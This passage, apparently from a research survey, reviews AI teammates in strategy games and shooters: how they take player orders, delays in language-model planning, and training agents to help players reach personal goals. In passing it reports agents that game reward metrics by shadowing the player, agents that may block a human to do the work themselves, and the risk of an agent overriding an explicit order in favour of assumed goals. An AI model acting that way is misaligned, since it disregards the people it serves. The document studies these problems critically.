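A player whose call gets no response doesn't know whether the agent missed it, misread it or rejected it. Mirsky describes five steps for an assistant that may disobey. The assistant should know its standing goals, work out what the person wants now, infer how the person plans to achieve it, and check whether that plan conflicts with the standing goals. If it does, the last step is to mediate, which doesn't have to mean refusing.

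The Honor of Kings agent does only part of this. It estimates whether a call is worth answering but does not infer the plan behind it. If it rejects the call, it does something else. Mirsky also cites an argument that disobeying an order requires understanding it. By that test, an agent that never considers the caller's event is hardly disobeying when it stays away.

The agents' own signals can fill some of this gap, but the system does not link them to earlier calls. It sends them on a 20-second schedule and chooses them for a randomly selected human. If a player calls for the dragon and an agent then signals the top lane, the player may take this as a counter-proposal when it isn't one. A "no" or "not now" from the agent would be clearer, and would let the player look for help elsewhere before the fight begins.

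Tencent has since built an agent for a different kind of game that also follows only some player orders. The company presented it in August 2026 with a demonstration in the shooting game Peacekeeper Elite, according to Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*. The agent separates tactical requests from casual chat and weighs them against the state of the battle. It accepts a call to retreat if its health is low and the nearby buildings are unsafe. If a player tells it to find a vehicle while it is fighting an exposed enemy at close range, it refuses and keeps fighting.

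This agent takes in what the player said, so it can consider the requested action as well as a place on the map. Inven Global gives no figures for how often the agent refuses or whether players agree with its refusals. Jing-Wen Yang, who presented the work, said one remaining problem is making the agent's intentions and reasoning readable to players.

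## Language models as interpreters during play

The Honor of Kings agent cannot act on typed or spoken messages because no part of it turns words into goals. A general-purpose language model can do this without special training, since it has already learned ordinary language and usually a lot about popular games. But it often takes several seconds to answer, and a unit under attack may die in that time.

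Most systems therefore divide the work between a language model and a faster program. The model reads a summary of the game together with the player's words and writes a plan. The program carries out the plan and keeps the units busy while the model works on the next one. Hu and colleagues divided the work of playing MiniRTS between an instructor and an executor in much the same way, but in these systems a person supplies the intention.

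The faster program is often a behaviour tree, a branching list of checks and actions that the game runs through at every step. A spearman's tree might first check whether an enemy is within reach and, if so, have the spearman attack. Otherwise the spearman moves towards the nearest visible enemy or, if it sees none, towards the place named in the plan. Developers write these trees by hand, which makes the units quick and predictable but limits them to behaviour the developers anticipated.

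### One spoken order, stage by stage

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for StarCraft II. The player still uses the mouse and keyboard but can also talk to an adviser, which can change how a behaviour tree runs the economy and the army. In one example, the player says, "I want to play a sky army style", and the order then goes through six stages.

1. **Speech recognition.** A small speech model converts the recording to text. It may mishear the game's invented names, and the language model then receives a wrong sentence with nothing to mark it as wrong.
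2. **Summary.** Another component condenses the state of the game, first moment by moment and then over a longer stretch. If it leaves out the enemy's new anti-aircraft defences, the adviser can't take them into account. The summary also starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete.
3. **Interpretation.** The language model suggests two flying units, Mutalisks and Corruptors. The player didn't say how soon to switch or whether to keep any ground troops, so the model has to guess. This stage is usually the slowest.
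4. **Approval.** A synthetic voice reads out the suggestion, and the player accepts it or asks for something else. This takes more time, but it gives the player a chance to catch a misreading.
5. **Translation into settings.** The system adjusts the behaviour tree to match the approved plan. If the tree has no setting for what the player wants, the order is lost here, even if the model understood it perfectly.
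6. **Execution.** The tree has to collect resources, construct the right buildings and produce the units before the player has an air force.

In the example, the player next says that the army should probably include some ground units too, and the adviser recommends keeping a small ground force. The first order had not specified whether to include ground units.

The game does not stop during these stages, because the tree continues with the old policy:

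action = tree(current policy, current state)

new policy = language model(summary, last action, player's instruction)

The first line applies at every step of the game, while the second applies only when the player says something. A slow adviser is therefore usable for decisions such as which army to build, but much less suitable for an order like "retreat", because the army would keep fighting while the player listened to the proposal.

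### Adaptive Command with twelve players

Ma and colleagues tested the system with four novices, four intermediate players and four experts. The novices had played for less than 50 hours, while the experts had played for more than 1,000 and had reached grandmaster, the game's top rank. Each participant played six games against level 6 of the game's built-in AI, three with Adaptive Command and three without, and the researchers varied which came first. The table shows the researchers' percentages as numbers of games.

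| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with it | Instruction following (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediate | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Experts | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Only the novices won substantially more games with the system. If all 24 of their games were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. But the games came from only four people, and one quick learner could account for several of the wins. Even if all four novices had done better with the system, four people would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The intermediate players won two more games with the system, and chance would produce at least that large a gap about two times in three. The experts won every game in both conditions, so the test could not have shown any benefit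 to them.

Adaptive Command gave novices both an adviser and a behaviour tree that could already run a base, while in the other games they had to do everything by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the adviser or the tree caused their wins, and a larger sample would not resolve this. A novice might win just as often by switching on the tree and saying nothing. Testing that would have required a third condition with the tree but no adviser.

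The scores for instruction following are weak evidence too, because the research team scored its own system. The team also didn't check what the tree would have done after a different instruction, the comparison that exposed the ineffective commands in MicroRTS. The players themselves rated helpfulness, and the experts' low ratings are informative because they go against the developers' interest. Ma and colleagues suggest that the system could not handle the more complex plans experts asked for.

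They also write in their abstract that the system particularly helps players with disabilities. Speech control could well help them, but the study grouped participants only by experience and reports no results for disabled players. It does support the claim that a novice with this whole package of help can sometimes beat an opponent that is normally too strong, and is likely to be pleased with the help.

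### Human plans for armies of a thousand

*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) presents HIVE, a system for orders that are hard to give with a mouse, such as splitting 700 soldiers among nine bridges. The player describes a strategy in words and can place labelled markers on the map. A language model then writes a plan in several steps. Each step lists groups of units, a destination and a behaviour tree for each group, and a test of whether the step is complete. One step can wait for another, so two groups can both get into position before either attacks.

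The researchers wrote ten slightly different wordings of each of five human plans and gave all 50 to nine language models. No players took part. The table shows how many of each plan's ten wordings led to a win with the three best models.

| Human plan | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through four marked points to the objective | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Follow a described route through the forests | 4 | 2 | 3 |
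| Guard all the bridges with a mix of units | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spread squads across the map, with archers protected | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Find each enemy group's weakness and exploit it | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 50 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

The models did well when the player had marked exact locations and much worse when the models had to infer them from a description. Anne and colleagues attribute the poor results on the last plan to the models' difficulty finding enemy groups in a long list of unit coordinates. Combining words with map signals therefore looks more promising than replacing signals with words, at least for models of this generation.

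As in the earlier experiments, a win is only indirect evidence that the army followed the player's orders. The marker test comes closest to measuring this, because the order almost completely determines the army's route.

Small changes in wording could turn a win into a loss. The versions differed in details such as "north" or "top", and "archers" or "long-distance units", which a human teammate would hardly notice. Some of the variation may have been chance, because each model wrote only one plan for each wording, and the researchers note that language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at their most predictable setting.

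The human plans helped. When the prompt only asked the model to find a good strategy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o won no games on the forest route, where they had won seven out of 20 with a plan. They also stopped winning the battle that called for squads across the map. On the bridges, Claude still won three times, but its typical result was worse than with a plan.

A model's explanation does not reliably match its plan. In one example, Claude told the player that there were ten bridges when there were nine, then correctly divided the army into nine groups and won. A model could also give a sensible explanation and then a plan that sends units to the wrong place. Anne and colleagues suggest letting the player review the plan before it starts. This review would help more if the game drew the destinations on the map.

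HIVE never revised a plan during a battle. The models typically took 4 to 12 seconds to answer, and most plans ran for 10 to 20 seconds, so a correction could easily arrive after the fighting was over. The models tested were also early ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released just before the paper was published, won 26 of the 50 battles in a preliminary run, compared with 19 for its predecessor.

### What a delay costs

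*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that late commands in StarCraft II often went to units that had already died or moved. The paper's system, SEMA, shortens the description of the game that the language model reads, and answers in 0.5 to 1 second. It won 88% of fights between two groups of three marines. Without the shortening, each answer took 1.4 seconds and the win rate fell to 50%. Irrelevant detail in the longer description may have confused the model and caused part of that fall.

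*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of delay better by testing the same models in a small shooting game that either waited for every answer or advanced one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds. When the game did not wait, a character with no new action stood still. In the cooperative level, four characters, each controlled by a copy of the model, collect coins while turrets fire at them, and the team receives a score between 0 and 1.

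| Controller | Median response time | Score, game waits | Score, 250 ms steps | Score, 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Hand-written rules | under 1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game paused for its answers. When the game kept running at 40 milliseconds a step, about 80 steps passed during each answer, and Gemini did worse than two much weaker models that responded faster. Adding memory and several rounds of reasoning improved Gemini's score when the game paused, but it also raised the response time to 5.9 seconds, and at 40 milliseconds a step this version scored lower than the plain one.

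In *ROAR*, all the language models lost to hand-written rules at the fastest setting. This is a good argument for the two-part design, since the models had no faster program to keep their characters moving. A language model that only sets goals for such a program does not need to respond as quickly. *ROAR* did not test that arrangement, and none of its characters took orders from a person.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the order. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published a log of a StarCraft II game in which a language model's plan included a second base. The system accepted the plan 1 minute and 34 seconds into the game but did not start building until 2 minutes and 57 seconds, because it first had to save up 400 minerals. Another ten seconds of processing would have made little difference to that order, but ten seconds is too long when the order is to pull a dying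 unit out of a fight.

### Speed, cost and strength in 2026

Recent work shows how well language models can play strategy games by themselves. In the systems described next, nobody gives orders during the game, so their win rates don't show whether they would obey a player.

JEV-Star divides the work between two hosted models without training either of them on the game. JEV picks one action at a time from a list of legal options, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra writes the longer plans, which take a median of 27.6 seconds to generate. The system requests a new plan about once a minute or when something important happens, and JEV keeps acting on the old plan until the new one arrives.

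JEV-Star won all four of its full games against levels 5 to 7 of the built-in AI. Level 7 is the strongest that doesn't cheat. It lost its one game against level 8, which can see more of the map than a normal player. Four games are too few for a reliable win rate, but the wins are a clear advance on earlier language-model systems. SEMA won nearly all its full games but faced only the two easiest levels.

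The plans seem to help because they restrict what the faster model can do. Playing alone, JEV kept buying whatever it could afford and never held more than 335 minerals, so it could not build a second base in 20 minutes. It also ordered a retreat within two seconds of five of its six attacks. Under a GPT-6 plan, the game software blocks low-priority purchases until there is enough money for the base, and an attack has to last a minimum time. The researchers also changed other parts of the system, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from planning.

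The same mechanism would matter for a player's orders. If a player says "save up for a second base", something has to stop the fast program from spending the money, and showing it that sentence at every step isn't enough. JEV-Star could probably accept such an order through its planner, but the player would then wait about half a minute for a new plan.

On average, a full game cost $3.71 in model fees at September 2026 prices, or about 27 cents a minute. Planning accounted for 96% of the fees. This is affordable for research but expensive for a game that people play for hours every week. A planner that ran only when the player spoke could cost much less.

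Speed is not the only remaining problem. In Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, the game pauses while the model thinks, which removes the effect of delay. The game is Beyond All Reason, an RTS with much larger armies than StarCraft II. Models and human players used the same interface and played alongside or against the game's built-in AIs. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had these win rates:

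| Type of game | Model, easiest level | Model, hardest level | Humans, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Two against two | 83% | 20% | 100% |
| Three against four, on the smaller team | 17% | 0% | 80% |

Even with unlimited time to think, the model did far worse than people when it played with allies, the setting most relevant to AI teammates. The comparison does not include the strongest current models, such as the GPT-6 Astra planner in JEV-Star. The allies were also scripted programs that did not give instructions, so a model that coordinates poorly with them might still do well with a person who says what they want.

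The agent that Kim and colleagues built uses conditional plans, which would be useful for following orders. Each plan can include conditions that let a group of units move on to the next command without waiting for the language model. Without these conditional plans, the agent's win rate in duels at the middle level fell from 43% to 13%. The language model could translate a player's order such as "if attacked retreat south" into a conditional plan in advance, and the units would then retreat as soon as they were attacked.

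### Deciding when to use the larger model

Another solution for urgent orders is to use a large model only when a smaller one is not enough. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes a companion that takes spoken orders in Arena Breakout: Infinite, a first-person shooter from Tencent. A small, fast language model called BERT-FID divides each order into parts and labels the action and object in each. It also outputs a confidence score. If the score is below a set threshold, the system passes the order to a larger model, which writes a short program from ready-made actions such as "move" and "attack".

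This works only if the small model is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers therefore trained it on two kinds of order at once. For orders it should handle, they trained it to give the correct answer. For orders beyond its ability, they trained it to spread its probabilities evenly, by rewarding high entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the model is choosing among four actions. If it gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. In the second case no action has a high probability, so the order falls below the threshold and goes to the larger model.

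In a test on 2,550 orders, the system sent 402 to the larger model and interpreted 88.6% of all orders correctly. Accuracy was 74.9% with BERT-FID alone and 90.8% with the larger model alone. When an ordinary small model replaced BERT-FID, the system sent only 229 orders to the larger model and its accuracy dropped to 83.1%, apparently because the small model too often assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

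With the threshold, the same hardware could process 813 orders a second instead of 245, but interpretation took 470 milliseconds with both models, compared with 392 with the larger one alone. The threshold therefore mainly benefits the company that pays for the servers. The larger model was small by current standards. With a much slower model, such as the planner in JEV-Star, the same method could also save the player a long wait on simple orders.

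### Finding the object a player means

A player who says "take cover behind that tree" has not said which tree. The companion has access to a database of the objects in the game, with their names, positions, sizes and the spots around them that offer cover. It searches in three steps:

1. It compares the player's words with the names of the objects.
2. If none of the matches is good enough, it compares the words with pictures of the objects.
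3. It ranks the candidates by how far they are from the player and whether they lie in the right direction.

The companion may therefore choose an object that is closer or in front of the player over the one that best matches the words. Given a longer description, it starts with the largest area and narrows the search to the object. If told to find a cardboard box behind the red sofa on the first floor of the motel, it locates the floor, then the sofa, then the box. But it can't find "the second window from the left on the second floor", because the search doesn't represent how parts of a building are arranged.

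The complete system handled 87.2% of orders correctly and took 613 milliseconds on average. That time appears to cover interpreting the order and finding the object, so speech recognition and the companion's movement would add to it. In a session of about 25 orders, a player would see roughly three mistakes.

The test may favour the system. Players gave each of the companion's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down during the game. The researchers treated approved responses as the correct answers, and annotators supplied answers only where players had rejected the response. Another system could therefore have lost marks for responding in a different but reasonable way.

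Wei and colleagues also asked 24 regular players to compare the companion with random human teammates, a menu of fixed commands and playing alone. Players preferred the companion for carrying out commands accurately and for interacting with a teammate, but the study did not collect win rates. All 24 had used the companion before, so they may have liked it more than a typical player would.

Unlike the Honor of Kings agent, this companion explains its refusals aloud. When a player orders it to shoot a teammate, it answers, "Negative. No friendly fire!" It also refuses requests for actions that its behaviour tree lacks, such as a countdown. However, it can reply with a confident "Copy that" when it has misunderstood the player.

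The researchers believe the system could work in MOBAs with small changes, but they have not tested this. An RTS would probably be harder. In a shooter, most orders concern one character and something nearby, while an RTS order such as "hold the north while I expand" names no unit or object and may apply for several minutes.

### Voice-commanded squadmates in commercial shooters

Game companies are now trying this design with the public. Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, tested an AI partner named Ella from 17 June to 1 July 2026. The company's announcement, reprinted in 蕃新聞's *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), describes a small language model that runs on the player's device and takes spoken orders in Chinese, English or Korean. Krafton says that Ella responds to orders about movement and looting with very little delay, and takes the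 conversation and the state of the match into account when discussing tactics. This design again separates urgent orders from ones that can wait.

Running the model on the player's device avoids sending requests to a distant server and paying a fee for each answer, but limits the model's size. Allan (2026) reported in *I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce* that many players were sceptical. The article appeared on the day the test began, so it mostly records expectations. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was due to give a talk in November on lessons from the live test, titled *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026).

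The chip company Qualcomm has added a similar system to Starship Troopers: Extermination. The abstract of its AI and Games Conference talk, *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), describes a language model that turns a player's voice command into a plan for the whole squad, while the game's existing software still moves the characters. *Ubisoft Built AI Squadmates That Listen* reports that Teammates, a Ubisoft research prototype, uses Google's Gemini.

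All three are shooters. The companies have an interest in making the technology sound ready, and neither Krafton's announcement nor the two talk abstracts include figures for how often the squadmates do what players ask, how long they take or how often a team wins with them.

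## Helping players with goals they have not stated

An AI teammate that takes spoken orders can act only on what the player says, and players leave a lot unsaid. A player who calls the team to the dragon in Honor of Kings may also want to land the final blow, join the fight that follows and stay alive. Saying all this could take longer than the fight, and players can't use a map signal to say "leave this kill to me". Some wishes are also awkward to say aloud because they put one player ahead of the other four.

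In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to help players with goals they did not state during the match. Several of them had previously built the signalling system for the same game.

### What players want besides winning

The researchers asked 30 experienced players (15 experts and 15 ordinary players) what they wanted from a match. Each could vote for up to five of eight listed goals and add others. The eight were victory, a high MVP score, highlights, kills, few deaths, participation, resources and seeing more of the map. The MVP ("most valuable player") score is the game's rating of a player's overall performance.

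A high MVP score received the most votes, ahead of victory. Participation, highlights and resources completed the top five.

The survey shows that many players have personal goals besides winning. It doesn't show that they would give up a win for a better score, because a player who chose both winning and a better score gave each goal one vote, even if winning mattered far more to them.

The game has since given players another reason to care about their own results. In June 2025 it began awarding stars, which count towards a player's rank, for personal performance even on the losing side, according to Level Infinite's *Honor of Kings Prepares to Roll Out Its Most Ambitious Update* (2025). The performance rating partly reflects teamwork, because it includes assists and participation, according to ONE Esports. Even so, a player on the losing side can now earn a star when a teammate with a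 lower rating does not.

### Rewarding only the difference the agent makes

The obvious way to train a helpful agent is to add the human's rewards to its own. Gao and colleagues defined these rewards to match the four personal goals. For example, the human earned one point for a kill or an assist, lost one for dying, and earned two for a highlight, such as killing two enemies in quick succession. During training, a program that imitates human play took the human's place.

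The difficulty is that people achieve some of their goals without help. In these invented examples, the agent affects the human's reward in only two of the three cases:

| What the agent does | Human's reward with an ordinary teammate | Human's reward with this agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks behind the human, who easily wins a fight | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Protects the human from an ambush | −1 | 1 | 2 |
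| Takes a monster the human was about to kill | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that received the human's full reward would get 3 for walking behind the human and only 1 for the rescue. It could easily learn that staying close to a successful player is the best way to help. This is a credit assignment problem, because training requires determining which of the human's achievements the agent caused.

The opposite mistake is to reward an agent only for what it does itself. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) warn in *AssistanceZero* that such an agent may have a reason to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work instead. They were training a building assistant for Minecraft, but the same thing can happen in Honor of Kings when an agent competes with its teammate for a monster.

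Gao and colleagues' solution, reinforcement learning from human gain (RLHG), has two stages. In the first, the human model plays alongside WuKong, the agent trained only to win. A network learns to predict how much personal reward the human will go on to earn from each situation. This prediction, V₀(s), is the baseline. In the second stage, the baseline stays fixed while a copy of WuKong learns to improve on it. The human gain from action a in situation s is

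gain(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s)

where G is the discounted sum of the human's future personal rewards. Another network estimates the average gain among the actions that help in that situation. The agent then learns from

A + α × (gain − average positive gain)

where A is how much better the action was than usual for the agent's original aim of winning, and α sets the importance of the human's goals.

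Suppose helpful actions during the ambush produce an average gain of 1.5. The rescue produces a gain of 2, which is 0.5 above average. If leaving its lane counts as −0.6 by the agent's original measure, then with α = 2 the total is −0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so training makes the rescue more likely. With α = 1 the total is −0.1, so training makes the rescue less likely.

Gao and colleagues chose α = 2. Higher values improved the human model's personal results but lowered the win rate, and at very high values the team lost so many games that the MVP score fell too. Training the agent to help also weakened its ordinary play, so half the training games used teams of only agents.

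### The agent that followed the human around

In simulated tests, four agents of the kind being tested and the human model played against four WuKong agents and another copy of the human model. Gao and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of three kinds of agent: WuKong, RLHG and a simpler version called human reward enhancement (HRE), which added the human's rewards without calculating the gain.

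Both RLHG and HRE improved the human model's results on all four personal goals, and RLHG did best on most of them. But HRE won far fewer games. Its agents followed the human model throughout the match, apparently to increase its participation and highlights, and neglected the rest of the game. RLHG agents also followed the human model more than WuKong did, but their win rate fell only slightly.

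The gain formula's role in RLHG's success is less clear. HRE also subtracted a prediction of the human's reward, as many reinforcement learning methods do to reduce noise. It predicted the reward of a human playing with the current agent, while RLHG predicted the reward of a human playing with the original WuKong. In theory, this difference should not change which action the agent prefers. In the ambush, for instance, subtracting the same number from the values of helping and staying away leaves helping ahead by the same amount.

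RLHG's advantage may therefore come from less noisy training, or from ignoring actions that brought the human no gain. According to the paper's main text, training filters out such actions, but the detailed pseudocode filters them only when updating the estimate of the average gain. Adding only the filter to HRE would show how much it contributes.

### Better personal results, slightly fewer wins

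The 30 players from the survey's two skill groups then played 20 matches each. Each player's four teammates were either all WuKong agents or all RLHG agents, and the player did not know which. Gao and colleagues left out HRE because it lost so often.

| | Experts with WuKong | Experts with RLHG | Ordinary players with WuKong | Ordinary players with RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
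| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Agent's behaviour was reasonable (1–5) | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Agent helped with personal goals (1–5) | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

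With RLHG agents, ordinary players did better on all four personal measures than experts did with WuKong. The increase in MVP score was large compared with the usual variation in scores, but the increase in resources was much less certain.

The fall in win rate could be due to chance. If every player had ten games with each kind of agent, each group played 150 games with WuKong and 150 with RLHG. The experts won 78 with WuKong and 70 with RLHG, and the ordinary players won 51 and 45. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a combined gap at least this large about one time in four. The much larger simulation also showed a small fall, so helping probably lowers the win rate, but the human tests were too small to measure by how much.

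Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lower win rate. The ratings only partly support this, because players could hardly have noticed a drop of five percentage points, which amounts to half a win over ten games. To find out whether players would accept a lower win rate for a better experience, researchers would have to tell them about the drop or let them play long enough to notice it.

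The instructions may also have favoured RLHG. Gao and colleagues told players beforehand that their teammates would help with their individual goals, and the tutorial explained which goals. Players paired with WuKong may have rated it lower for not giving the promised help. But the researchers also asked players to win as often as possible and paid a bonus for each win, which should have made them less tolerant of an agent that gave up wins to help them.

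The players' comments suggest that they noticed the difference in behaviour. One expert wrote that the RLHG agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do", while another participant said that WuKong's agents left them feeling "isolated and undervalued". In one recorded scene, WuKong competed with a player for a monster, while the RLHG agent left it alone and the player got the reward. Gao and colleagues chose this scene as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the RLHG agent yielded to a player.

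### Four goals for every player

The RLHG agent uses the same four goals, with the same weights, for every player. Gao and colleagues fixed the goals in advance, based on the survey, and the agent does not find out what a particular player wants. It observes the human's recent play and can adapt how it helps, but it would still try to increase the participation of someone who prefers to fight alone in a side lane. Players can't correct it, because it receives no signals or messages.

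A higher score also doesn't always mean a better game. *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) tested an AI companion with 24 people in a virtual reality puzzle game. The companion stayed out of the way, carried out commands, discussed a plan before helping, or solved the whole puzzle itself. Participants had the least work to do when it solved the puzzle, but they also enjoyed the game less and felt less challenge and autonomy. Solving a whole puzzle is a much more extreme form of help than leaving a monster for a teammate, but the gain formula still counts every extra point as an improvement, including points the player would have preferred to earn without help.

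An AI teammate can infer a player's goal from what they do. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, only the human could see the plan of the house to be built. The assistant had to predict which block belonged in each place by watching the human, then choose actions that would help given its uncertainty. If it built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it could work out the correct height and remove the others.

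Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. Applying the method to Honor of Kings would be harder. The Minecraft assistant could learn from thousands of simulated games in which the researchers knew the goal because they had supplied the house plan. Nobody has a comparable record of what each Honor of Kings player wanted at each moment.

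Another approach avoids guessing the goal. *AvE* (2020) proposed training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence their actions have over what happens next. In a MOBA, such an agent might keep escape routes open or keep the player's hero healthy, which helps with many plans. But *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that empowerment can conflict with a goal that requires giving up other options. A player who commits to a dragon fight gives up other options, so an agent trained to preserve them might hold back when the player most needs its help.

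### Orders, enjoyment and the rest of the team

An assumed goal can also conflict with an explicit order. Suppose a player tells an agent to guard the top lane, then gets into a fight near the dragon. Joining the fight could increase the player's participation and perhaps earn them a highlight, so an agent trained like RLHG would have a reason to leave the lane, even though the player would see that as disobedience.

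The player's order should normally take priority over the assumed goals, because it is direct evidence of what this player wants now, while the survey shows only what 30 people wanted in general. The agent could still use the assumed goals to decide whatever the order leaves open. For example, an agent told to attack the dragon could do so but leave the final blow to the player. Nobody has tested combining orders with assumed goals in this way in Honor of Kings.

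The interests of other human teammates are harder to reconcile. All five players share a victory, but only one can take a given monster or strike the final blow against an enemy. In Gao and colleagues' tests, each team had one human and four agents, so no other person gave up a monster or lost a match for that player's benefit. If the true drop in win rate is close to the five percentage points they measured, a team would lose about one extra game in 20. With several humans on the team, people who received none of the help would share those losses.

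Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this conflict in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, an assistant on a five-by-five grid helped a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursued separate goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened over the next three steps, and compared this with their effect when the assistant acted at random.

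The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. The assistant sometimes caused this without being hostile, by leaving the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not help the user. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place, which has no close equivalent between teammates in Honor of Kings. But a player whose agent teammates have all gone to help someone else is in a similar position to the bystander left in a corner.

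Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's influence equally. They tested it on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The new assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Equal weights are only one choice, and it isn't obvious what weights would be right for a team where one person wants to win and another wants to practise.

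Gao and colleagues provide a way to adjust the balance between helping and winning. WuKong's original network estimates how well the match is going, and the system converts this estimate to a number between 0 and 1. The agent helps the human with personal goals while the number is above a threshold ξ, and otherwise plays to win. It always helps when ξ is 0 and never helps when ξ is 1. In games with the human model, raising ξ increased the win rate but worsened the human model's results on its personal goals.

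The threshold limits the risk to the team, but it also gives players the most help when they are already ahead. A player who expects to lose and wants to protect their personal rating would get no help, even though the ranking system introduced in 2025 gives them a reason to protect it.

Gao and colleagues suggest setting the threshold ξ according to the human's preference, which is simple when the team has only one human. If there were several, a player who chose a low threshold would put everyone's match at risk. A game could instead use the highest threshold any of them chose, so the agent would put one player's goals ahead of winning only when all of them had accepted the risk.

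## Testing with human players and what it costs

Only the players could say whether an agent had helped them with their personal goals. But in both Honor of Kings papers, Gao and colleagues describe testing with people as expensive, and they compared most versions of their agents without human players. By their own figures, paying the players was a small part of the cost.

### Running a study

The game's provider recruited 30 players for each Honor of Kings study and withheld their names from the researchers. All of them had played for more than three years, so neither study shows how beginners would work with the agents. Before giving written consent, the players read that their teammates and opponents would be AI agents, that they should try to win, and that they could stop at any time or have their data deleted. An ethics committee approved each study. For the 2023 study, this was Tencent's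 committee, which the paper calls a third party even though the researchers worked for Tencent.

People new to a game also need practice, or the results will mostly show them learning the rules. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested AI partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. The 241 participants watched a rules video and answered questions about sample positions. Anyone who got too many wrong could not continue. Participants then played four games with each of two partners, and the first game with each did not count.

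Researchers usually hide which agent a participant is playing with, so that nobody favours the one the researchers built. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 130 students play the cooking game Overcooked with AI chefs that looked the same except for the colour of their hats. Hiding the agent's identity worked less well in the 2023 Honor of Kings study, because the silent agents never sent a signal and a player could tell them apart from the others within minutes.

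In that study, every player played with all three kinds of agent, so no agent had a higher win rate just because it was given stronger players. This method becomes impractical with many agents. Siu and colleagues had eight, so each participant played with only two, which gave about 60 participants per agent.

Players also improve or get tired during a session, which helps or hurts the agent they play with last. The usual remedy is to vary the order of the agents. Li and colleagues kept the five kitchens in the same sequence and shuffled the agents within each, so they could compare agents but not kitchens. Small studies cannot balance the order completely. Three agents have six possible orders, and ten participants cannot be divided evenly among them.

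The agents' speed is another problem, because a program can win by reacting faster instead of cooperating better. The agents in both Honor of Kings studies performed about as many actions a minute as top professionals. The researchers slowed their reactions only to expert level, so ordinary players still had teammates that reacted as fast as experts.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, removed the difference in speed. Their version of Overcooked moved forward one step only when every player, human or AI, had chosen an action. A 400-step game took three to six minutes, compared with about one minute in Li and colleagues' real-time version. The extra thinking time makes this a fair test of planning, but it would not show whether a teammate responds to "retreat" before the unit dies.

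### The price of 600 games

The 2023 paper states that participants "tested 20 matches" as the only human on the team. If that means 20 per player in all, the 30 players played 600 games of 10 to 20 minutes, or 100 to 200 hours. They were paid $5 a game and another $2 for a win, so they earned between $3,000 and $4,200 in total. If they played equally often with each kind of agent, the published win rates imply about 189 wins and about $3,380 in pay. Experts also played some games in teams of two or three, which would add at most $2,100.

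The sentence could also mean 20 games with each of the three kinds of agent. That would triple the figures to 1,800 games, 300 to 600 hours and $9,000 to $12,600.

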